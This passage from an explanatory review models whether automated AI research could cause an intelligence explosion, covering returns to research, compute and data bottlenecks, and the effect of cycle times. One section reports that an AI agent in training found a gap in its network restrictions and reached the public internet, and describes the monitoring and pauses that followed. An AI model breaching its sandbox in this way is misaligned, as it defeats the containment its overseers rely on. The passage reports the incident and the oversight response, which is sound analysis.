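The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, without waiting for new chips. The automated workforce could also be equivalent to about 20 million human researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more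 to run than current systems.

Chan and colleagues weigh this against diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. Their worked example covers only diminishing returns. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

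| Doublings of A | A compared with the start | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Total time (months) | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

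If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is still doing all of the research and improving itself. For example, if β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.74, r is 0.73, the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals. Each doubling then takes about 21 percent longer than the last. Five doublings take 34 months instead of 14, and the sixth takes almost a year.

The 17-month figure also depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data hardly constrain. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference determines how fast it accelerates. Ho and Whitfill warn that they could not estimate the two exponents well separately, and only hope that the ratio is reasonably reliable. They call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, because these mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but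 reduce the difference to 0.195, and the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

Chan and colleagues' example also starts from the present pace of progress, as if automation had no immediate effect. Going from thousands of researchers to millions would multiply E by about a thousand. With λ at 1.40 in the equation, progress would be 16,000 times as fast on the first day. Leaving out this jump is sensible, but it means the example applies the equation to the workforce's later growth and not to the initial increase.

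### Where the equation must fail

If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example continue to shrink by the same proportion, their lengths add up to a finite total:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, so A would become infinite less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. The equation has to stop working before then. Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits.

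A distant limit on software quality wouldn't change the timetable much. Forethought assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation. In the worked example, a millionfold gain takes 20 doublings and arrives after 18.7 months, a couple of days before efficiency becomes infinite. By then a doubling would take about 18 hours. Something else would presumably slow progress long before software reached such a limit, because having more researchers isn't enough to let them propose, run and learn from experiments at that speed.

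The equation leaves out this constraint. Doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Ho and Whitfill point out that, according to the equation, enough researchers would make software progress infinite almost immediately. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, so we can learn little from those tests about a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

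Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how much research can be done in parallel. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better simulators and ways of coordinating work would let more engineers contribute at once, but somebody has to develop those first.

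In his model, the outcome depends on how fast these coordinating tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual result stands and r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If they improve more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

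In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient. He says researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Why the true value may be lower or higher

The estimates of r could also be wrong because software progress is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures for its speed. They assume that research effort, counting both people and computing power, has tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort gives very different answers, depending on which figure one uses:

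| What the estimate covers | Software gain per year | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training, a widely used estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which gives returns of 1. The returns to labour alone would be lower than the table shows, because computing power counts as part of the effort here.

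The top two rows illustrate why estimates of r may be too high. Researchers usually can't observe software progress directly, so they measure how much AI has improved, subtract what the growth in computing power would explain, and credit the rest to better software. But some software ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress credited to software may therefore be due to growth in computing power.

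Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect unless T also grows. Someone who measured progress while both were growing would conclude that better software has high returns, and would wrongly expect it to keep raising capability with a fixed stock of chips.

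They also reply that AI companies may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were building ever larger systems and had little reason to look for anything else. If computing power stopped growing, human or automated researchers would start looking for ideas that need less of it. We can't tell from past data how many such ideas there are.

Estimates of r may be too low, mainly because most of them cover only a model's main training (see the bottom row of the table). They leave out post-training enhancements and the supporting software that lets a model use tools. If those gains are as large as the tenfold estimate implies, r could be about twice the usual figure. Doubling it could overstate r, though, because research effort in these newer areas may have grown faster than effort overall.

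Counting researchers may also understate the value of better ones. Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The choice of which people to count could also bias r. Leaving out adjacent fields that contributed ideas makes r look too low if those fields grew more slowly than the field under study, and too high if they grew faster.

This uncertainty carries over to the period before full automation, when people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration in this period, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. If the returns to research are 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Even when Cunningham and colleagues accept a probably exaggerated report from Anthropic's engineers that AI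 makes them four times as productive, they calculate that recent gains have been about 9 percent per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although they think the gains per point are increasing. But if the returns to research were 2.1, as in the bottom row of the table, the threshold would be about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent would exceed.

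## Inputs and tasks that can hold back the loop

The research equation in the previous section has a single input, effective research labour. Once AI does the research, better software supplies more labour, and r determines whether progress accelerates. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. If any of these stays scarce while labour grows, progress can slow even with r above 1. Eth and Davidson think the software loop is probably strong enough for an explosion, but they name the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model as the two main obstacles.

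### A hundred times the labour with the same chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company that minimizes its costs responds by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and drivers are close to perfect complements, since a hundred drivers sharing one taxi can't carry more passengers at once than one driver can.

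Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this idea to AI research. In their model, research effort F depends on computing power for experiments, K, and on labour, L:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Give the two inputs equal weight, start both at 1, and then raise labour a hundredfold while the chips stay the same:

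| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu then replace E with F in the research equation and let AI supply the labour. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is 1, only labour's share of the weight counts, so r has to exceed 3 when that share is one-third. This is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell by two-thirds when the computing power for experiments stopped growing. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

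With σ at 0.9, the model rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but research effort could still grow 500-fold before the shortage of chips stopped it. Anyone who uses a σ below 1 to argue against a dramatic acceleration therefore also has to show that it is well below 1.

### What four AI companies' choices imply

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff, pay, chip rental prices and computing power, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They checked how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to pay.

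Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold in the example above, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. But in another version, where the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

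The two results differ because, relative to wages, a unit of computing power became much cheaper, while the companies' largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. The companies shifted their spending towards computing power as its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. But they also spent a growing share of their money on the large experiments as those became more expensive, which suggests that they had no good replacement for them.

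So the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. An algorithm that suits a small model may be a poor choice for a large one, so a company that wants to be sure has to test it at close to full size. A fixed stock of chips limits how many of these tests it can run. Better algorithms don't raise that limit, because they increase what the company can do in its main training runs by the same proportion, and the experiments have to grow to match. Better extrapolation would help. If researchers could predict the behaviour of a full-size model from runs a thousandth of its size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-off gain like that would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but AI researchers that kept getting better at extrapolation could keep loosening the constraint.

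The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, which is a serious problem for estimating how companies respond to the price of those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10 percent. The two figures may cover different things, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about this ratio.

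The baseline result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a different price calculation lowered the baseline σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

AI may also get better at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, found that recent models' efficiency with experimental computing power doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simulations using the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, better judgement alone drove an intelligence explosion 51 percent of the time when each doubling took about 8 points, and 88 percent of the time when it took 4.6. The 88 percent figure depends on assumptions about parts of research judgement that *TasteVal*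 did not measure, but it is a reason not to treat the stock of chips as a fixed limit on how much researchers can learn from experiments.

### Tasks that only people can do

Research also consists of many tasks, and automation reaches some of them before others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, makes the best-known argument that this prevents an explosion. Suppose that the tasks are complements, so that doing one very well can't make up for neglecting another. As machines take over some tasks, the output of those tasks becomes plentiful and cheap. The remaining tasks then account for more and more of the cost, and progress on them sets the overall pace. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and because of it the paper emphasises full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

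The weak-link effect is stronger when more work is left for people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates the most research that a fixed human staff could support if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited. The maximum is h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the original amount, where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

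| Tasks only people can do | Maximum research, σ close to 0 | Maximum research, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

When people do only a tenth of the tasks, the whole staff can move to that tenth and do ten times as much of it. If tasks can partly replace each other, abundant automated work raises the maximum further. The formula generously assumes that staff can switch tasks freely, but a good programmer isn't necessarily good at choosing research directions. Even so, the tasks left to people hold back progress less as automation spreads.

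In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research tasks never reaches zero, yet an explosion can still happen if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both must improve because greater capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, while greater efficiency doesn't speed up the tasks left to humans, which limit overall progress.

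Tadepalli compares each with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2023 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people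 could do before. These estimates give returns of 3.45, well above 1.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The simulations also leave out experimental computing power, so the result applies only if the shortage that Whitfill and Wu studied doesn't limit progress first. The capability return seems more doubtful than the efficiency return, because it assumes that only a task's length makes it hard to automate. Some short tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real, may be harder to automate than a week of routine programming.

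### Loops through chips and the wider economy

All of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed. But AI can help design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) links software, hardware and the wider economy in one model. Progress in each sector can speed up progress in the others, so loops that would fade on their own may accelerate together.

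Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises the pace of its own progress by 0.6 percent and the pace of the other's by 0.5 percent. If software improves by 1 percent and hardware stays fixed, the pace of software progress rises by only 0.6 percent, so software's percentage growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent, so both percentage growth rates rise. With more sectors, the same test uses a table of all these effects. Cunningham and colleagues, who draw on this model, explain that growth accelerates when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of its loops, exceeds 1.

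This is also a reply to the weak-link argument. Growth in the linked model can explode before AI has taken over every task, as long as automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for AI research alone. The weak-link argument therefore holds for an AI that excels at a fixed set of tasks, but is much weaker if that set keeps growing.

A simple version of the economic loop is already running. Better models bring AI companies more revenue, which they spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. So even if experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, software progress would slow to a pace that the growing supply of chips could support, but it wouldn't stop.

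Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts the possibilities by how much of the supply chain AI has to automate:

| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | 50% | A trillionfold (10^12) |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | 75% | 10^18-fold |
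| Full-stack | AI research, chip design, and the building and running of chip factories | 90% | 10^23-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The chances rise down the table because each row adds a loop to the ones above it. The evidence for chip design is fairly strong. In the past, each doubling of hardware research led to roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, although the figure for AI labour alone would be lower. For factories, Forethought argues that doubling the number of robots could double the number they build, and that any improvement in their design would push the loop past the threshold. That argument assumes robots can mine, transport, build and repair without people. Forethought calls all of its numbers very rough, and they exclude the effects of regulation and conflict.

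Adding loops makes acceleration more likely but slower to start, since new chip factories take years to build. In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves. The full-stack loop starts at about the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s and becomes extremely fast only later. In its bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion ends after a thousandfold gain, and hardware slowly takes over. Evidence that chips limit software research would therefore count against a sudden explosion much more than against an eventual one.

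### Limits on data

AI developers also need data. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers data the foundation of progress in algorithms. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he repeats a saying in the field that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets. When he worked on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score. If much of AI progress comes from such finds, more research labour may help less than the research equation implies.

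Another worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation as rare facts disappear and small errors build up. This would directly obstruct a loop in which AI supplies its own training data, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls the worry outdated. Collapse mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output, and developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several models as sources, and removing duplicates and poor examples.

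These methods are easiest to apply where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. For a question such as which research project deserves a year of effort, good examples are scarce and it may take a year to find out the right answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite economists who expect shortages of good data to hold AI back, and a study that found that most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the data they had. A shortage of data could therefore slow progress in some abilities much more than in others, including some that matter for AI research.

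### Putting millions of researchers to work

More labour also helps less if the researchers get in each other's way. Trammell gives two reasons why AI companies can't run every experiment at once. Some steps in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let companies run more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with different plans and learn from each other's results.

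Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over from people. But copies also share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make AI researchers more varied than any human team, but for now he considers their similarity a severe limitation.

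Lambert is more pessimistic. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from early 2026, he accepts that AI is now central to AI development, but he expects so much waste that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of thirty or forty agents, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI systems that direct other agents to have the same problem, and he thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

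He also thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could limit the loop. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, the others become the bottleneck, as in Thorstad's algorithm example. Progress would speed up for a while and then fall back, which they call a "growth spurt".

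Lambert's last source of friction is competition for chips within companies. He doubts that executives would give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI researchers working alone. In the 2025 essay, he argued that if research had a strong feedback effect on revenue, companies would make serving customers a far lower priority. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that expected an explosion might still serve customers to pay for its next data centre.

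Lambert supports these points with experience rather than measurements, and at least one may not hold for long. If AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments as fast as *TasteVal* measured, the intuition of top researchers may stop being scarce. His point that similar agents repeat each other's work is harder to dismiss, and Trammell's proposed experiment with growing teams of agents would test it directly.

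In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed many of the same obstacles, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any one of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When people stop the loop

People can also interrupt the loop on purpose. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It also put its largest training run on hold. On September 20, an AI agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation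 of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

An 11-day pause matters little when AI software takes months to double in efficiency, but it would matter more during an explosion. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, so the pause would delay progress by about two-thirds of a doubling. But a pause only delays the loop, since r is unchanged when training resumes.

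OpenAI's new safety monitoring has a more lasting effect. The work it covers needs about 20 percent more computing power, which slows that work once but doesn't weaken the feedback. The monitoring also puts people back into the loop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. As research gets faster, a rule like this could make human judgement one of the scarce inputs.

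But one company's pause doesn't bind its rivals. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

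## How the duration of each cycle limits growth

The research equation assumes that progress is continuous, so each improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, developers often have to build the improvement into a new model, then train, test and deploy that model, which can take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University works out how this delay affects growth mathematically. He concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential, but that reaching infinity at a finite date is much harder than the usual equations suggest.

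### When a curve reaches infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any p above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. To find out whether all super-exponential growth does this, Ord lets the rate of growth be any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

When capability is at level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

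t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges to a finite value, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) also has to stay above zero, because otherwise A would stop growing before reaching infinity.

If A starts at 1 and grows at the rate f(A) = A², it reaches a level X at time 1 − 1/X. This time is less than 1 for every X, so A becomes infinite at t = 1. If f(A) = A, it reaches X at time ln X. This time has no upper limit as X increases, so A eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

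The case f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach X is log(log X) − log(log A₀), which also has no upper limit, although it increases extremely slowly. The solution is

A = A₀^(e^t)

This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It soon produces enormous numbers, but A is finite on every date.

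The roboticist Hans Moravec had come close to this boundary years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He imagined computers producing all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge grew exponentially if their speed was proportional to the existing stock of knowledge, and became infinite at a finite date if their speed was proportional to the square of that stock. He was surprised to find a singularity in a range where he had expected none.

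A sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), shows that an exponent of 1 + 1/n makes the curve infinite at t = n, so an exponent of 1.01 gives a singularity at t = 100. Moravec also tried f(A) = A(1 + log A), which has no singularity and can start from A = 1. Squaring the factor (1 + log A) brings the singularity back, at t = 1.

| | f(A) = A^1.01 | f(A) = A(1 + log A) | f(A) = A² |
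|---|---|---|---|
| A at t = 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| A at t = 1 | 2.73 | 5.57 | infinite |
| A at t = 2 | 7.5 | 595 | no solution |
| A at t = 10 | about 38,000 | a number with 9,566 digits | no solution |
| Infinite at | t = 100 | never | t = 1 |

The middle column has no singularity, yet it is far ahead of the left-hand column until almost the last instant before t = 100.

In Ord's example of how A log A growth might arise, A is the number of AI researchers. Each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A, so their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil also thought this form more plausible than a power above 1, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few equations fall in this narrow zone, and Ord accepts that a little duplicated work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to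 find, could easily push growth out of it. Double exponential growth would therefore be a rare special case if progress were truly continuous.

### Growth in separate steps

Feedback loops often work in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the sound gets louder in steps of that length. If the microphone is close to the loudspeaker, the steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the growth well. The steps in AI development can last months or years, and a continuous equation can then be badly wrong.

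Take the equation dA/dt = A², which makes A infinite after one year if t is in years. Now suppose that AI improves only once a year, and that each improvement adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the yearly values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, ...

The next value is about 3.3 million, and after ten years A has 209 digits. As long as each step takes a year, A stays finite for every choice of f(A), because any finite period contains only finitely many steps and each step adds a finite amount.

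Shorter steps bring the result closer to the continuous curve. If AI improves every month and each improvement adds A²/12, A is 6.9 after one year, when the continuous curve is already infinite, and about 5.9 million after eighteen months. Ord compares this to compound interest, where adding interest daily yields more than adding it yearly. The difference is modest with ordinary interest but huge with super-exponential growth. Reaching infinity requires compounding infinitely often.

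The delay can slow growth considerably long before a curve approaches infinity. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, each doubling of software efficiency takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after 19 months. Their equation assumes that better software enlarges the automated workforce immediately. If the workforce instead benefits only every three months, when a new model is ready, efficiency rises about 50-fold in 18 months, compared with about 1,900-fold in the continuous version. This comparison adjusts the pace of the delayed version so that the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. Progress in the delayed version is still accelerating after 18 months, since efficiency more than triples in the next three.

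Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for the time it takes to go round the loop once. This differs from the doubling time. In the yearly example, A rises 43-fold in the fourth year, so it doubles about every 2.2 months on average. In the fifth year it rises 1,807-fold and doubles about every 1.1 months. The doubling time is heading towards zero, which looks like the approach to a singularity, but the generation time is still twelve months and A stays finite.

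### The two conditions for a singularity

If the generation time can change, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves a theorem for loops of this kind. Call the length of the first cycle T₁, the second T₂, and so on. Capability A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The lengths of all the cycles, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., add up to a finite total.
2. A eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue.

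The first is the "Zeno condition", named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a limited time. Without it, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. The second is the "boundlessness condition". Without it, even infinitely many cycles can't take A above some ceiling. If both conditions hold, all the cycles finish by a definite date, and by then A has passed every level.

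An endless series of cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero fast enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows very slowly but without limit, passing four years at the 31st cycle and ten years at the 12,367th. If they last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4 of a year, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total never exceeds two years. Even if each cycle is only 10 percent shorter than the last, all of them fit into ten times the length of the first.

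Ord uses two extreme cases to show how the theorem's two conditions differ from the way people usually imagine an explosion. In the first, the nth cycle lasts 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 2, A grows to 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite because the cycles shrink slightly too slowly. In the second, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 101 years, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

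A curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if its slope becomes infinite. The slope here is the gain from each cycle divided by the time the cycle takes. Larger gains make the curve steeper, but no finite gain can make it infinitely steep unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero.

Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on how capable AI was some time ago. If that delay is fixed, growth can be super-exponential but can't reach a singularity. The result therefore doesn't depend on AI arriving in distinct generations, which matters because developers release new models, tools and training methods on overlapping schedules.

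### Solomonoff's example with a shortest possible cycle

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described a loop whose cycles get shorter. He assumed that the work of computer scientists doubled the computing power a dollar could buy about every four years. Once AI could do as much research as the human scientists, there would be twice as much research, and the next doubling would take two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more AI systems to do research.

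Solomonoff calculated when growth would become infinite at three rates of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price could buy capacity equal to the whole human research community, growth became infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Spending a hundred times less therefore made the time to the singularity less than five times as long. He did not expect growth to become truly infinite, but he thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years.

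Ord uses a simpler version, essentially the "speed explosion" that Chalmers described, in which AI designs the computers it runs on. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third 6 months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the speed has no upper limit, so it becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

Now suppose that no cycle can be shorter than one month, perhaps because someone has to manufacture and install the new chips:

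| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Months taken, no shortest cycle | Months taken, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about a million | just under 48 | 61.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The two versions are identical for the first five doublings. After that, computer speed in the version with the minimum grows exponentially, doubling every month. This removes the singularity, but computers still become a million times faster in just over five years, only about 13.5 months later than without the minimum.

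A longer minimum slows growth much more. If no cycle can be shorter than a year, a millionfold speed-up takes 21 years. Any minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time, so we learn almost nothing about how dramatic the growth will be from knowing only that a minimum exists.

### How short AI's cycles could become

Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI improves through many loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. Designing a better process for a model's main training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its supporting software within seconds.

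The fastest loops are also the weakest on their own. An agent could repeatedly redesign its supporting software, but if the model inside never changed, Ord would expect the gains to run out quickly. Lasting improvement also needs the slower loops, each of which probably has a minimum duration. For example, AI might shorten a training run by making training more efficient, but the run would still take some time.

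If the cycles can't get any shorter, the outcome depends on how much each one adds. Ord considers it plausible that each cycle would improve AI by a fixed percentage. An explosion would then begin with exponential growth at a pace set by human researchers. As AI took over the research, the cycles would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once the cycles reached their minimum length, growth would be exponential again, but much faster. Finally, progress would slow as AI approached a ceiling.

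The third phase depends on the gain per cycle staying the same. In the yearly example, the cycles also have a fixed length, but each gain is proportionally larger than the last, so growth keeps accelerating. For that to happen in practice, the growing workforce would have to achieve more in each twelve-month cycle. By the fifth year, it would have to improve AI more than 1,800-fold in a single cycle, without using any of those improvements along the way. This seems unrealistic if, as Trammell argues, research can only happen in parallel up to a point, which supports Ord's expectation that growth would settle at some high exponential rate.

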